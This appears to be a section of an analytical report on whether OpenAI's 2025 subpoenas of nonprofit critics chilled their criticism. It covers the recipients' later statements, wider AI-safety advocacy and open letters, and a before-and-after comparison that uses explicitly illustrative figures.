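Encode's tone towards OpenAI became warmer in the summer of 2026, with good reason. OpenAI supported the Illinois law, including its audit requirement, two years after opposing SB 1047, which also required audits. Calvin said he was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. In the same article, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a plan to set national policy state by state while Congress was deadlocked. A count of hostile statements would record Calvin's remark as a loss of criticism, even though he was responding to OpenAI's move towards his position.

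### The other five recipients

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed no sign of retreating. It invited Johnston, who had also received a subpoena, onto its podcast for an episode called *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. It also kept paying for videos about the dangers of AI. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, boasted to the Inquirer that a recent declaration on AI policy had attracted both Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader.

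Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation kept criticizing OpenAI's structure in much the same tone after the attorneys general approved it. "There’s a bazillion conflicts of interest here," she said in an article carried by LAist. She later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's nonprofit and its business were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles."

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) was also still speaking that autumn. On November 11, 2025, three months after the first subpoenas, its lawyer Tyler Whitmer discussed the restructuring for nearly two hours on a podcast, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025). This single interview is a much thinner record than Encode's and doesn't cover what LASST did in 2026.

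There is even less record of what Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) did afterward, but that isn't evidence that they stopped speaking out. Ekō campaigns against many large companies and might have moved on to another one for many reasons.

CANI's cause, at least, survived. In December 2025 Ballotpedia (2025) described a proposed California ballot initiative that would create a state board with the power to reverse nonprofit conversions, including any since the start of 2024. The initiative has no confirmed link to CANI. Its organisers published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for money, even though OpenAI had spent months looking for secret payments from Musk to its critics. The organisers evidently weren't afraid of how this would look, though the appeal also suggests that they didn't yet have the money.

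### Bell's objection and the search for a backlash

Bell complained about the coverage of the subpoenas and told Field that the subpoenas themselves were "a bit of a distraction technique." If she is right, pressure can weaken criticism even while it makes the critics better known.

This is unconvincing as an account of OpenAI's motives, because the company served the subpoenas privately, and the publicity came from the recipients and did OpenAI a good deal of harm. It is more plausible as a description of what happened. Going by the chapter times, Johnston's episode on the FLI podcast spent about 17 minutes on the subpoena and his response to it, and about seven on *The OpenAI Files*, the group's main work on the company. The episode took its title from the subpoena, though most of the remaining time went to transparency and regulation.

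The press returned to the restructuring at the end of October, when the attorneys general approved it. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* collects articles from several outlets, including one in which Bell repeats her demands for an independent valuation and independent governance. The diversion came at a bad time for her, because the decision had been made by then. It probably didn't change the outcome, since the attorneys general did not depend on newspapers to learn about the issues. Field's article on the subpoenas also explained Bell's concerns to readers who might never have read an article about a nonprofit's valuation.

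The subpoenas brought attention to some recipients, above all Encode, but it is much less clear that they brought money. None of the seven has published a figure for donations that resulted. Encode's growth since then is consistent with publicity attracting donors, but funding was growing across the whole field. In July 2026, for instance, Public First Action started a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Someone who gave to Encode that year may not have known about the subpoena.

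### Critics in the wider debate

Many of OpenAI's critics in early 2026 were fighting its proposed California ballot initiative, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and had little to do with the restructuring. On February 12 Encode and the children's group Fairplay said they were glad OpenAI had decided not to go through with the initiative (Fairplay, 2026). A month later a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups wrote to ask the company to withdraw it fully, so they evidently didn't think the matter was over.

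The coalition argued that the initiative's protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote in a letter quoted by EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed it. That record included at least seven lawsuits by families over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

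The reasons EPIC gives for the letter are all about children and the initiative itself, which suggests that the letter was not a backlash against the subpoenas. The lawsuits would probably have brought the new critics into the argument even without the subpoenas.

Meanwhile, the safety movement was paying to reach a larger audience. One eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced video creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research told the Inquirer that there was now plenty of research and that the field needed people to explain it. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel that got 1.8 million views, although Green leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is "silly".

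This greatly increased the volume of warnings about AI, but a warning about AI is not always a criticism of an AI company. The video maker Drew Spartz, for example, shifted from covering industry developments to telling stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. He thinks people respond better to stories, and nothing suggests that he was afraid of the companies. Still, a story about a fictional AI destroying the world is less awkward for OpenAI than coverage of omissions in a real safety report. Counting only videos about AI danger would not reveal that change.

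The largest protest from inside the industry was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Within about two months, the heads of several leading developers were themselves calling for a slower pace. The 2024 letter on the right to warn had only thirteen signers, six of them anonymous, but it accused companies of silencing their own staff. Employees seem to have been willing to sign in large numbers when their employers more or less agreed with them, which is little evidence of whether they would sign a letter their employers hated.

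An exchange that September shows a similar difference between critics who left and those who stayed. Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, wrote that the people there were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. *Well, That Sounds Bad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both men by name. Hubinger's statement is remarkable for a senior employee, but it was an estimate of what AI might do, while Coxon accused the company itself of recklessness.

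In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers said more than a thousand people had signed within a week.

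The best-known signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose careers do not depend on Anthropic. Another was Max Tegmark, FLI's president, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed personally in 2025. He was plainly still willing to sign an attack on a frontier developer, though this time it was Anthropic. He probably chose Anthropic because it was ahead in the race and about to sell shares, not because he feared OpenAI. The statement is also evidence against the view that the safety movement is a front for Anthropic.

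All of these people used their names, whereas many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted in October 2025 would not. The two groups may hardly overlap, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that critics had become less afraid. Famous professors, heads of large nonprofits and people who have already resigned can sign almost anything. The director of a five-person charity that needs a grant next year has more to lose, and a list of signatures can't show how many such people decided not to sign.

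### A before-and-after comparison

Of the critics that had not reported a subpoena by October 2025, the Tech Oversight Project most closely resembles those that received one. It worked with The Midas Project on *The OpenAI Files*.

| Group | Subpoena | Before August 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Yes | Co-published *The OpenAI Files* | Accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and investigated Acutus |
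| Encode | Yes | Opposed the restructuring and sponsored SB 53 | Opposed OpenAI's ballot initiative and backed the Illinois law |
| San Francisco Foundation | Yes | Led a petition against the restructuring | Criticised the new structure |
| Tech Oversight Project | None reported | Co-published *The OpenAI Files* | Attacked Leading the Future and OpenAI's part in it |

Both co-publishers spent part of 2026 investigating or denouncing Leading the Future's network. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) attacked the network for paying influencers on TikTok and Instagram without disclosing the payments. Tech Oversight Project changed its subject without having been subpoenaed, which suggests that The Midas Project did so because the news had changed.

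Their tone differed a little. In another press release, the Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC, while Johnston introduced his main conclusion about Acutus with "If I'm right." But in the same article, Johnston also accused Acutus of "blatantly lying." A subpoena might well make a writer more careful, but press releases are also usually harsher than investigations.

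Public Citizen, which had received no subpoena when Weissman commented on those sent to others, also kept criticizing the industry harshly. In 2026 its policy director J.B. Branch called the industry's hypocrisy "staggering and disgusting" after dozens of companies asked governments for help against AI cyberattacks (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*).

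A proper test would need counts, and nobody seems to have published any. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation would work. They give the average number of items critical of OpenAI that each group published in a year.

| Illustrative figures | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven subpoenaed groups | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Seven similar groups | 10 | 18 | +8 |
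| Difference between the changes | | | −5 |

The recipients published more than before (first row), but five fewer items than they would have if they had kept pace with the others (second row). This shortfall suggests that the pressure discouraged them from publishing, even though the increase alone looks like a backlash effect.

With so few groups, though, this result could easily be due to chance. If the year-to-year change had a standard deviation of about eight items across groups, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about nine. The true effect could then be anything from a loss of 14 items to a gain of four, a range that includes a severe chilling effect, no effect and a modest backlash. A study would need about 40 groups on each side, rather than seven, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of five items.

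The second row is also an unreliable estimate of what the recipients would have published without subpoenas. If fear of a subpoena had cut the other groups' output from 20 items each to 18, the recipients' real loss would be seven items, not five. If the other groups had instead taken over work that the recipients dropped, 18 would be too high an estimate, and the comparison would exaggerate the loss.

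Rising interest in AI causes a further problem, because it did not help every group equally. State AI laws were a major subject in 2026, which gave Encode a reason to publish more, but a community foundation in San Francisco had no similar reason. OpenAI also did not choose its targets at random. Most of them had been unusually active in opposing its restructuring in 2025, and they would probably have written less about OpenAI once that dispute ended, even without a subpoena. A researcher could reduce this problem by choosing comparison groups from other opponents of the restructuring, such as the more than 60 members of the Eyes On OpenAI coalition.

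Better counting would still miss changes in content, because the Midas Project's SB 53 allegation and a routine press release would each count as one item. It would help to record whether each item named a company, accused it of anything specific, and relied on confidential sources. But this would still miss Revanur's restraint, which consists largely of things Encode could have said but didn't.

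The comparison would also leave out anyone who wasn't yet running an organisation in August 2025, such as Oldham, a Californian who proposed ballot measures to create state watchdogs over AI companies. He dropped them under pressure from OpenAI and said he had been naive to try, according to Briefly's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI*. He told Politico that he had only wanted to raise awareness and never intended a serious campaign, so it may have taken little pressure to deter him. His case became public only because he had already made his proposals and was willing to talk to a reporter.
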